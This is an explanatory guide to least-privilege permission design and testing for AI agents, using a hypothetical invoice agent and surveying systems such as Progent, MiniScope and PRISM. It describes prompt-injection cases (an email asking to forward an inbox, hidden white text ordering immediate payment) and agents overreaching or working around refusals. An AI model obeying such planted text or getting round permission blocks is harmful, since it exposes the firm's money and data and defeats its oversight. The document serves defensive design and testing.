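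Other tests also suggest caution about letting a model decide. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models judging proposed actions wrongly held back authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the classifier Anthropic uses to approve its coding agent's actions missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%).

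### Taking permissions away one at a time

A more reliable way to find out whether an agent needs a permission is to take it away and see what happens. Luo and colleagues define the necessity of a tool *t* as the difference it makes to the chance of success:

*N*(*t*) = Pr(success with *t*) − Pr(success without *t*)

The assistant that files bug reports succeeded 93% of the time with all its tools. Its success rate fell to 5% without the tool that reads files in cloud storage, and to 8% without the tool that creates a report. Removing the command line, the tool for deleting files or the tool for sending email made no measurable difference.

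Testing every combination of tools would take far too long, so PRISM runs a limited number of such experiments in a resettable test environment and trains a model to predict the rest. Luo and colleagues compared its predictions with those of two simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with most tools removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often agents call a tool | 66.8% | 55.4% |
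| Asking a model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% |

The second column matters more for least privilege, because a good permission set leaves out most of the available tools. All three methods did worse in that column, and counting calls was not much better than chance.

The invented firm can run a simple version of this test without PRISM because its agent has only six permissions. It could remove one permission at a time and process 100 old invoices each time, for 600 runs in total. Without permission to read goods receipts, the agent might still draft 100 payments, some of them for goods that never arrived. The firm therefore has to check whether each draft was correct and include some invoices that should fail. If 2% of invoices are for missing goods, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none, and the permission would then look unnecessary.

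Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead when one can substitute for another. Suppose the agent could find a supplier's bank account either in the supplier's record or in an old payment. It would still work if it lost permission to read one of them, but it couldn't draft anything if it lost both. The firm should therefore remove one permission and test again before considering the other.

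The order of removal then determines which permission remains, so there may be more than one minimal set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem and notes that work on least privilege for agents can overlook it. In the example, the firm should probably keep access to the supplier's record, because access to old payments would also reveal what the firm has paid.

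### Four ways to narrow permissions automatically

The invoice agent has a fixed policy because its job is fixed. A general-purpose assistant needs different permissions for each request, so researchers have tried to narrow them automatically. PRISM chooses a set of tools before a session begins. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describe systems that also adjust permissions as the work proceeds. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which adds a penalty for holding permissions over time.

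| System | What it restricts | How its developers tested it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Each tool call and its details | Two sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks | Little or no change in task success |
| MiniScope | Groups of related tool calls | Invented requests to ten real applications | 1–7% more running time, plus requests for confirmation |
| PRISM | The tools available for a type of task | 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools | Task success of 78.2%, against 79.4% with full access |
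| Elastic least privilege | How much access an agent holds, and for how long | A short illustrative simulation | No measurement yet |

#### Progent

Progent checks every tool call against rules that cover the tool's name and the details of the call. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more permissions. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the rules allow it to send Slack messages only to that name. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

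A language model writes these rules and updates them as the agent learns more. A separate program then proves whether an update allows anything the old rules didn't. Progent automatically applies an update that only narrows the rules, but an expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, one of the two test sets, 6% of updates were expansions.

Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the other test set, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore depended largely on the model that wrote the rules, which mostly didn't add dangerous permissions, and much less on the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. A policy that stayed fixed after the first request did worse than automatic approval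 on both security and completed tasks.

Luo and colleagues got weaker results from Progent. Agents using it completed 76.3% of tasks, about three percentage points less than with full access, and 20.5% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark led to at least one high-risk action. But they tested a different setup, in which they wrote Progent's rules by hand for each type of task instead of letting a model update them.

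#### MiniScope

MiniScope works with OAuth scopes, the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it. In simplified form, let *c*(*s*) be the cost of scope *s*, which is higher if the scope allows more tools. MiniScope chooses a set *X* of scopes to:

minimize Σ *c*(*s*) over the scopes *s* in *X*, so that some scope in *X* allows each planned call

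The user approves any new scope, and MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's calculation with asking a model to choose the scopes. Commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time, and openly available models only 20–34%. Using the calculation, they also found six real connections between assistants and applications with more access than necessary.

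The calculated set is minimal only for the plan the agent submitted. If the agent plans a needless deletion, MiniScope will find the smallest scope that allows it, and the user has to notice that the deletion is needless. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people might well stop reading the requests. MiniScope also can't block a harmful call within a scope the user has already approved.

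#### PRISM and its blast radius

PRISM is the only one of the four whose developers report a blast radius, but they define it more narrowly than the set of all possible outcomes. They first mark some tools as high-risk, mainly those that write data, run commands or send information out. They then draw a map of the agent's tools, with a link from one tool to another if the first tool's output could serve as input for the second, or if this happened in earlier runs. An attacker is assumed to gain control through one tool, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads. If *H* is the set of all high-risk tools and *R*(*e*) is the set of permitted tools that the attacker can reach from entry tool *e*, then:

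*BR*(*e*) = (number of high-risk tools in *R*(*e*)) / (number of tools in *H*)

PRISM looks for a set of tools that keeps this fraction, the blast radius, small for the worst entry tool while still allowing most tasks to succeed. If an accounting system had ten high-risk tools and the invoice agent could use only two of them, one to draft payments and one to write notes, the agent's blast radius would be at most 20%.

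On average, PRISM reduced the number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%. Task success fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of attacks on AgentDojo that led to a high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the agent needed to write data.

This is encouraging evidence that agents can lose most of their tools and still complete nearly as many tasks. But a fall to 15.9% doesn't mean that potential financial losses fall by the same proportion, because PRISM counts a tool that posts a message the same as one that releases a payment. The agents also failed about a fifth of the tasks even with full access, so a firm would not yet let them handle its accounts unsupervised. Luo and colleagues warn that real systems return more varied results than their simulations did. On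 the test set with the most tools, success was 71.3% and the blast radius was 23.6%.

#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of baseline permissions. The agent could temporarily add others within limits set by its owner, but never a combination that exceeds a fixed ceiling. Each added permission has a time limit and draws on a budget that refills slowly. In their example, an agent may hold permission to read for 60 minutes, but permission to write for only 20. The agent can see in advance how much of the budget each permission would use, so it has a reason to choose the option that uses less and to return a permission early.

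In one illustration, a coding agent has to repair a program. It first borrows permission to read the code, waits until it knows what to change before asking for permission to write, and returns both when it finishes. This costs 93 units and gives the agent write access for six minutes. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the cost would have been 240 units.

The ceiling does more for security than the budget because it forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. In a second illustration, an attacker's instructions lead the agent to borrow access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing any of them. This restriction remains after the agent loses access, because it may still have the contents in memory.

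Parkinson and colleagues state that their simulation is not an empirical result, and whether agents would respond to the costs is still unknown. The ceiling could also block useful work. The invoice agent reads invoices that anyone can send, looks at confidential supplier records, and creates draft payments. If creating a draft counts as changing something, the agent would break the rule on every matching invoice, and its owner would need to make an exception.

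### Permissions for the task or for the agent

The four systems reflect a wider disagreement about what permissions should be tied to. One view is that they should be tied to the current task. In Sharma and colleagues' approach, a user who asks an agent to send Bob $100 authorizes only that transfer. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects to giving an agent a fixed set of credentials for every task its role might involve. He points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

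Microsoft would give each agent a lasting identity but make its extra permissions temporary. The agent has a minimal role between tasks, receives more permissions when a task requires them, and automatically returns to the minimum afterwards. Microsoft says most real deployments keep the identity stable because a firm has to manage the agent over its whole life.

Microsoft has the better argument on identity. If the invoice agent became a new principal for each of 300 invoices a day, the log would fill with names nobody recognized, and the firm would have no single identity to disable in an emergency. On permissions, the case for setting them per task is stronger, because an agent paying one supplier has no reason to read another's prices. The two positions are compatible, since a stable identity can receive different permissions for each task. Noyan's own design includes a fixed ceiling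 for each role.

Task-based permissions require a task clear enough to translate into specific actions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests such a system on 100 user tasks, some of which had to be rewritten. One request referred to "necessary channels" without naming them. When the system can't match a call to the task, it asks the user, so vague requests lead to more interruptions, or to questions nobody is there to answer if the agent is running unattended at night.

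The invoice agent's tasks are clear, so the firm could issue a separate session policy for each invoice. Each session would let the agent read only that invoice and its supplier's record, open orders and receipts, and create one draft or one note. If the invoice contained a hidden request for other suppliers' prices, the agent couldn't look them up. If the agent got stuck in a loop, it could create at most one unwanted draft instead of 600, unless the fault also started new sessions.

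A program outside the agent would have to write each session policy. It should look up the supplier in the firm's own records, perhaps by the address the invoice came from, because a thief can write any name on an invoice. The program needs access to every supplier's data, so the firm would have to protect the program carefully. The agent would also find it harder to notice that two suppliers are nearly identical, since it could see only one of them.

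Separate sessions don't limit what many small actions add up to, either. If a dishonest supplier sends 50 false invoices, each session will look normal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on such totals as one of the two main gaps in current systems. The firm should therefore keep its daily limit on drafts even if it adopts a policy for each invoice. It could start with the fixed policy and first narrow access to purchase orders, because those contain the prices suppliers would most like to see.

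## What a permission error in testing tells you

The hypothetical firm has written a policy for its invoice agent and now tests the agent on old invoices with a copy of the accounting data. Some runs will produce permission errors, in which the system refuses an action because the agent lacks the right to perform it. People usually grant the missing right and run the agent again. The error then tends to disappear, but nobody has checked whether the agent should have attempted the action.

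### Granting the right and running again

Administrators had this habit long before AI agents. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview*, cite a study in which system administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases where they dealt with a refusal. In one online discussion about the Apache web server, the most popular answer was to turn off access control. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many such mistakes to trial and error and to software that gives administrators too little information about a refusal.

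Shen and colleagues also gave 20 people, 11 of them professionals, five problems of this kind. In one, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's university applications. Ten participants worked on it without help, and seven of them chose an insecure fix. Four people added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records. Two let every student see the applications. Either change would have given the volunteer access, so the volunteer would have had no reason to complain.

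For the other attempts, participants had a report from Multiview, a program that tries out different settings. The report listed several ways to allow the request, each granting as few extra rights as possible, and showed what else each change would allow. With the report, insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%, and participants finished 62% faster on average. One participant who had the report still added the volunteer to the officers' group.

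AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after errors "without investigating whether the access pattern is legitimate". Nobody revokes the added permissions later, which leads to what AWS calls "steady privilege creep that no single review catches". Permissions accumulate because errors prompt people to add missing ones, but no error prompts them to remove those the agent doesn't need.

If the firm granted its agent one unnecessary permission a month, the agent would have 18 permissions after a year instead of six. The number of pairs to check for dangerous combinations would rise from 15 to 153. Each addition would probably have a plausible reason. AWS adds that reviewers may struggle to tell an unused permission from one that somebody is keeping for a planned change.

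### What the error message contains

Most refusals in AWS identify the caller, the action, the resource and the reason, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*. A refusal for the invoice agent in the same style might look like this:

```
invoice-agent is not authorized to perform: ChangeBankDetails
on resource: supplier/2207
because no identity-based policy allows the ChangeBankDetails action
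```

The last line means nobody granted the permission. If a policy had prohibited the action, the message would contain "with an explicit deny" instead. An administrator should be more careful with an explicit deny, because somebody probably added it on purpose.

In early 2026, AWS began adding the identifier of the policy responsible to its access denied error messages, according to *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*. The identifier appears only if the caller and the policy belong to the same account or organization. If several types of policy block a request, the message includes only one, so the next attempt may fail for another reason.

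These details help an administrator find the rule, but they don't show whether the agent's attempt was part of its job. AWS's troubleshooting guide mostly recommends adding the missing permission or removing the prohibition. That's reasonable for an employee whose access somebody has already approved, but an agent may have tried to do something outside its job.

### Four causes of a refusal

| Cause | Evidence | What to change |
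|---|---|---|
| The task needs a right that somebody left out | The clerk can't process the same invoice without it either | Permissions |
| The agent overreached | The action is outside the written task, and nothing the agent read asked for it | Instructions or tools |
| Somebody misconfigured the identity or token | The caller, company or expiry time is wrong | Configuration |
| Outside text steered the agent | The attempt stops when the tester removes the text | Input handling |

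Checking the configuration first makes sense because it is quick and a test with the wrong identity reveals little about the agent. The error code can help. RFC Editor's *RFC 6750*, a standard for using OAuth tokens, has separate errors for an invalid token and for insufficient scope. *The Resource Server* gives the usual codes as 401 for an invalid token and 403 for insufficient scope.

The error code doesn't always show what went wrong. Microsoft says its Graph interface returns a 403 error if the token was meant for a different service, while an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site gives 401 for the same fault, so the tester should also check the token's details. Microsoft also describes a mismatch in which an administrator grants permissions for a program working alone, but the program requests a token for acting on a user's behalf. Granting more permissions of the same kind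 won't fix this.

To find out whether outside text caused the attempt, the tester can remove the suspicious passage and run the agent on the invoice again. Models' behavior varies between runs, so ten runs with the passage and ten without would be more convincing than one of each. Even an honest request in an invoice isn't a reason to give the agent another permission.

A missing right and overreach are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the agent has a valid token and acts without outside prompting. Zhou and Zhang point out that a right may be essential to an agent's plan but unnecessary for the task. If *G* is the set of permissions the agent has and *A*(π) is the set that plan π requires, the tester should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies:

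*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

If the agent could have completed the task with the permissions it already had, it should have done so. If not, the firm has to grant another permission or give the blocked part of the task to a person.

### Twelve refusals in 200 runs

Suppose the firm tests its agent on 200 old invoices, one per run, and 12 runs end in a refusal.

| Runs | What the agent tried to do | What the tester found | Diagnosis |
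|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read a purchase order | The purchasing department had already closed the order | Missing right |
| 4 | Change a supplier's bank details | The account on the invoice didn't match the supplier's record | Overreach |
| 2 | Read an invoice | The token was for the firm's subsidiary | Wrong token |
| 1 | Release a payment | The invoice contained a hidden instruction to pay immediately | Outside text |

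The agent was refused five purchase orders because of a mistake in the policy, which lets it read only open orders. The clerk also needs closed orders to match these invoices. The firm could let the agent read every order, but that would expose years of prices. Adding only orders closed in the past 60 days would be enough and would expose much less. The firm could also ask the purchasing department to keep orders open until the invoices are paid. That would leave the permissions unchanged but affect other people's work.

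After this change, the same five invoices would fail at the next step, which the agent had never reached before. The policy lets the agent read a goods receipt only if the receipt is linked to an open order. The firm has to correct that condition too and repeat the five runs.

The four attempts to change bank details are not a reason to grant a new permission, because the agent can already report a mismatch by writing a note. The firm should tell the agent to write the note and stop. If the agent's software offers a tool for changing supplier records, the firm should remove that tool. The accounting system should keep refusing the action in case the agent still attempts it.

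In the two runs with the wrong token, the test program requested access for a subsidiary that keeps its books in the same system. The firm should correct the company setting and repeat both runs. Until then, it has results for only 198 invoices.

The hidden instruction was in white text on a white background. The firm could give the agent only the fields it needs from each invoice, such as the order number, amount and account number, instead of the full text. This would block many hidden instructions, although an attacker could still put one in an item description. If the testers didn't plant the text, the firm should also check other invoices from the same sender.

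### If the firm had granted all 12 requests

A technician under pressure might grant every right listed in the log. The agent could then read every purchase order, change bank details and release payments, and the firm's records would accept tokens meant for the subsidiary. If the technician repeated the 200 runs, the five invoices with closed orders would still fail, this time at the goods receipt. One more grant might eliminate the refusals, and the test would then appear to have gone better.

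The new rights would also weaken the rule that drafts may go only to the account in the supplier's record, because the agent could edit the record to match any invoice and then release the payment without the clerk. The agent can't pay out anything from its own drafts now, but with these rights it could pay out up to 750,000 euros a day, the daily limit on drafts. It might also be able to release drafts that the clerk had created.

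The permission boundary would have blocked the agent from changing bank details or releasing payments, even after the technician added those permissions to its policy. But the technician would then have seen another error, and AWS's guide says to fix that error by adding the permission to the boundary. The boundary is useful here only if the technician can't edit it.

Even when a change is justified, it is worth checking what else it allows. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes ACtests, a program that lists the requests a change would newly allow or deny. In tests on 193 public configurations, it found 168 new vulnerabilities across 72 of them. Maintainers confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44.

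Multiview runs a similar check by repeating requests before and after a change. A full comparison for one university department's course websites would have required 5.05 billion requests, but the program narrowed this to 18,348 and finished in 28.8 seconds. The invented firm's agent has so few permissions that a short list of test requests would probably be enough.

### What a test without overreach shows

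Suppose the firm makes its corrections, runs another 200 invoices and sees no overreach. If the agent overreaches on a fraction *p* of invoices, the probability of seeing none in 200 independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)^200

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or 4.5 attempts a day at 300 invoices a day.

The test is still good evidence that the corrections helped. Before them, the agent overreached in four of 200 runs, or 2%. If the rate were still 2%, a set of 200 runs without overreach would occur only about 1.8% of the time. More runs would allow a tighter limit:

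| Runs without overreach | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Attempts a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The result also depends on which invoices are tested. All four attempts followed an account number mismatch, so a test set without mismatches might have shown no overreach even before the corrections. If one invoice in ten has such a mismatch, the agent will process about 30 of them a day. With 200 successful tests on mismatched invoices alone, the limit for this kind of overreach would be about 0.45 attempts a day, a tenth of the limit from a random set of the same size.

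Those tests wouldn't reveal overreach that has other causes. The testers should also make the accounting system time out occasionally, since Yang and colleagues found that temporary failures often led agents to use broader tools than they needed.

These calculations don't apply to hidden instructions, because attackers can keep rewording them until one works. The calculations also depend on the test invoices resembling future ones and on the firm continuing to use the same model and instructions.

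### Rights that never cause an error

Suppose the agent was mistakenly given permission to delete suppliers but never tries to use it during testing. The log will contain no sign of the problem. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that tests should examine the unauthorized effects an agent could still produce, as well as what it did.

They also separate blocked attempts, violations that succeeded, and legitimate actions that the system refused. In the firm's log, five refusals blocked unwanted actions and five blocked legitimate ones. Any violations that succeeded would be among the runs without errors, so the testers should check some of those too. For example, a note to the clerk might contain another supplier's prices.

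A simplified version of Zhou and Zhang's condition is useful here. If *W* is the set of effects the written policy permits and *S* is the set the working system allows, the firm wants:

*S* ⊆ *W*

A policy may limit an agent to emailing one person, but the agent's credential may grant a general right to send email. If the mail service checks only the credential, it will let the agent email anyone. A normal test may not reveal this if the agent emails only the right person.

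The firm can look for such gaps without a model. A tester can use the agent's identity to try each of the clerk's 34 other permissions, and the system should refuse all of them. The tester can also try to draft a payment of 10,001 euros, send money to an account that isn't in the supplier's record, create a 21st draft within ten minutes and read a paid invoice. These tests should use a copy of the data because any change the system fails to block will take effect.

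For the actions on the list, this is stronger evidence than hundreds of runs in which the agent didn't try them. But an attempt may be refused for a reason unrelated to the agent's permissions. If the test token has expired, all 34 attempts will fail even if those permissions are far too broad. The tester should confirm that the six permitted actions still work and check which policy caused each refusal. AWS says its new policy identifiers can help with the second check.

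The firm should also list any permissions that the agent never used in testing. Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) recommends tracking unused permissions alongside refused actions, though Oso sells access-control software. An unused permission may be worth removing, but the firm must first check that the test included the cases in which the agent needs it.

### Agents that request their own access

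An opposing approach treats refusals as a normal way for an agent to discover which permissions it needs. In *A transformational AI agent does not start with the permissions it needs*, Staykov describes a sample agent that starts a new task with almost no useful permissions. He argues that permissions chosen in advance are guesses that people rarely revisit and almost never reduce.

Staykov's agent works with Microsoft Graph. When Graph refuses a request, the agent:

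1. consults Microsoft's documentation to identify the missing permission;
2. searches the firm's access packages for one that contains it;
3. checks whether the package's rules let an agent request it;
4. submits a request, or gives the user a link so that a person can ask for it.

An identity team chooses the contents of each package beforehand, and Microsoft lets the team require approval before the temporary access begins. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, permissions granted directly last indefinitely and bypass any approval process. Staykov's design therefore has an advantage over the technician's habit of adding permanent rights.

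But the agent assumes it should have every permission the system refuses, and it is instructed not to give up after a 401 or 403 error. In the firm's test, such an agent would have looked four times for a package to change bank details and once for a package to release payments. It might also have looked for a package to fix the two wrong tokens, which needed a different setting.

Staykov's agent normally has to ask for confirmation before changing anything, but it can request access without asking. This is reasonable if somebody reviews each request carefully, but risky if the package grants access automatically, because a hidden instruction could then make the agent request a permission and use it.

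*AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, also treats refusals as part of normal operation. It can make the agent ask the user for access, or have a model propose permissions for the user to approve. In a third mode, called YOLO, a model creates and applies permissions without approval. *AC4A* recommends manual permissions as the most secure option and warns that prompt injection could manipulate a model that writes permissions.

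Letting an agent request its own access can be safe if its owner has already limited which packages it can request. The invented firm could offer its agent a package for merging two duplicate suppliers, but none for changing bank details or releasing payments. The firm should check each package's settings, because one Microsoft option makes a package available to all agents in the directory.

Before asking for more access, the agent should look for a way to finish with its existing permissions. Any request for permission to change data should need approval from a person who has seen the refused action and the invoice that led to it. The agent's explanation isn't enough, since it may repeat something a thief wrote. Any access granted should expire when the work is done and stay within a boundary that the agent can't edit.

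The firm should also leave this feature off during its first tests. Otherwise, the agent may get a missing permission before anyone has investigated why it was refused.

### The cost of refusing too much

A policy that is too narrow also costs money. The five wrongly refused purchase orders affected 2.5% of the test invoices, equivalent to 7.5 invoices a day. If the clerk needs five minutes to process each one by hand, this adds about 37 minutes a day, or 156 hours over a working year. At 30 euros an hour, that is nearly 4,700 euros a year, not counting any late fees, so letting the agent read recently closed orders is well worth it.

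False refusals can also cause security problems if impatient people grant broad access to get the work moving again. An agent may also try to get around the block. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) found that some agents did this when they should have reported the block and stopped.

The wording of the refusal may affect this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends naming who or what refused the action, stating that the action didn't happen, and forbidding workarounds where the rule is strict. For the invoice agent, the message could be: "Accounting policy blocked this change. The supplier's record is unchanged. Write a note for the clerk and stop."

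The software can also stop the agent after several refusals. This prevents a long series of retries, but may stop an agent that was about to try a legitimate alternative. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* does not settle how many refusals to allow. Oso considers a few refusals normal, but says a steady stream usually means the agent is stuck or testing its limits.

Some refusals are worth keeping even though they create work. At the rate in the first test, the agent would try to change bank details six times a day, or about 1,500 times a year. If the clerk needs ten minutes to resolve each mismatch by phone, the calls take an hour a day and cost about 7,500 euros a year. Letting the agent make the changes would save this money, but with an average payment of 2,000 euros, the firm would lose more than it saved if more than one change in 400 sent a payment to a thief.
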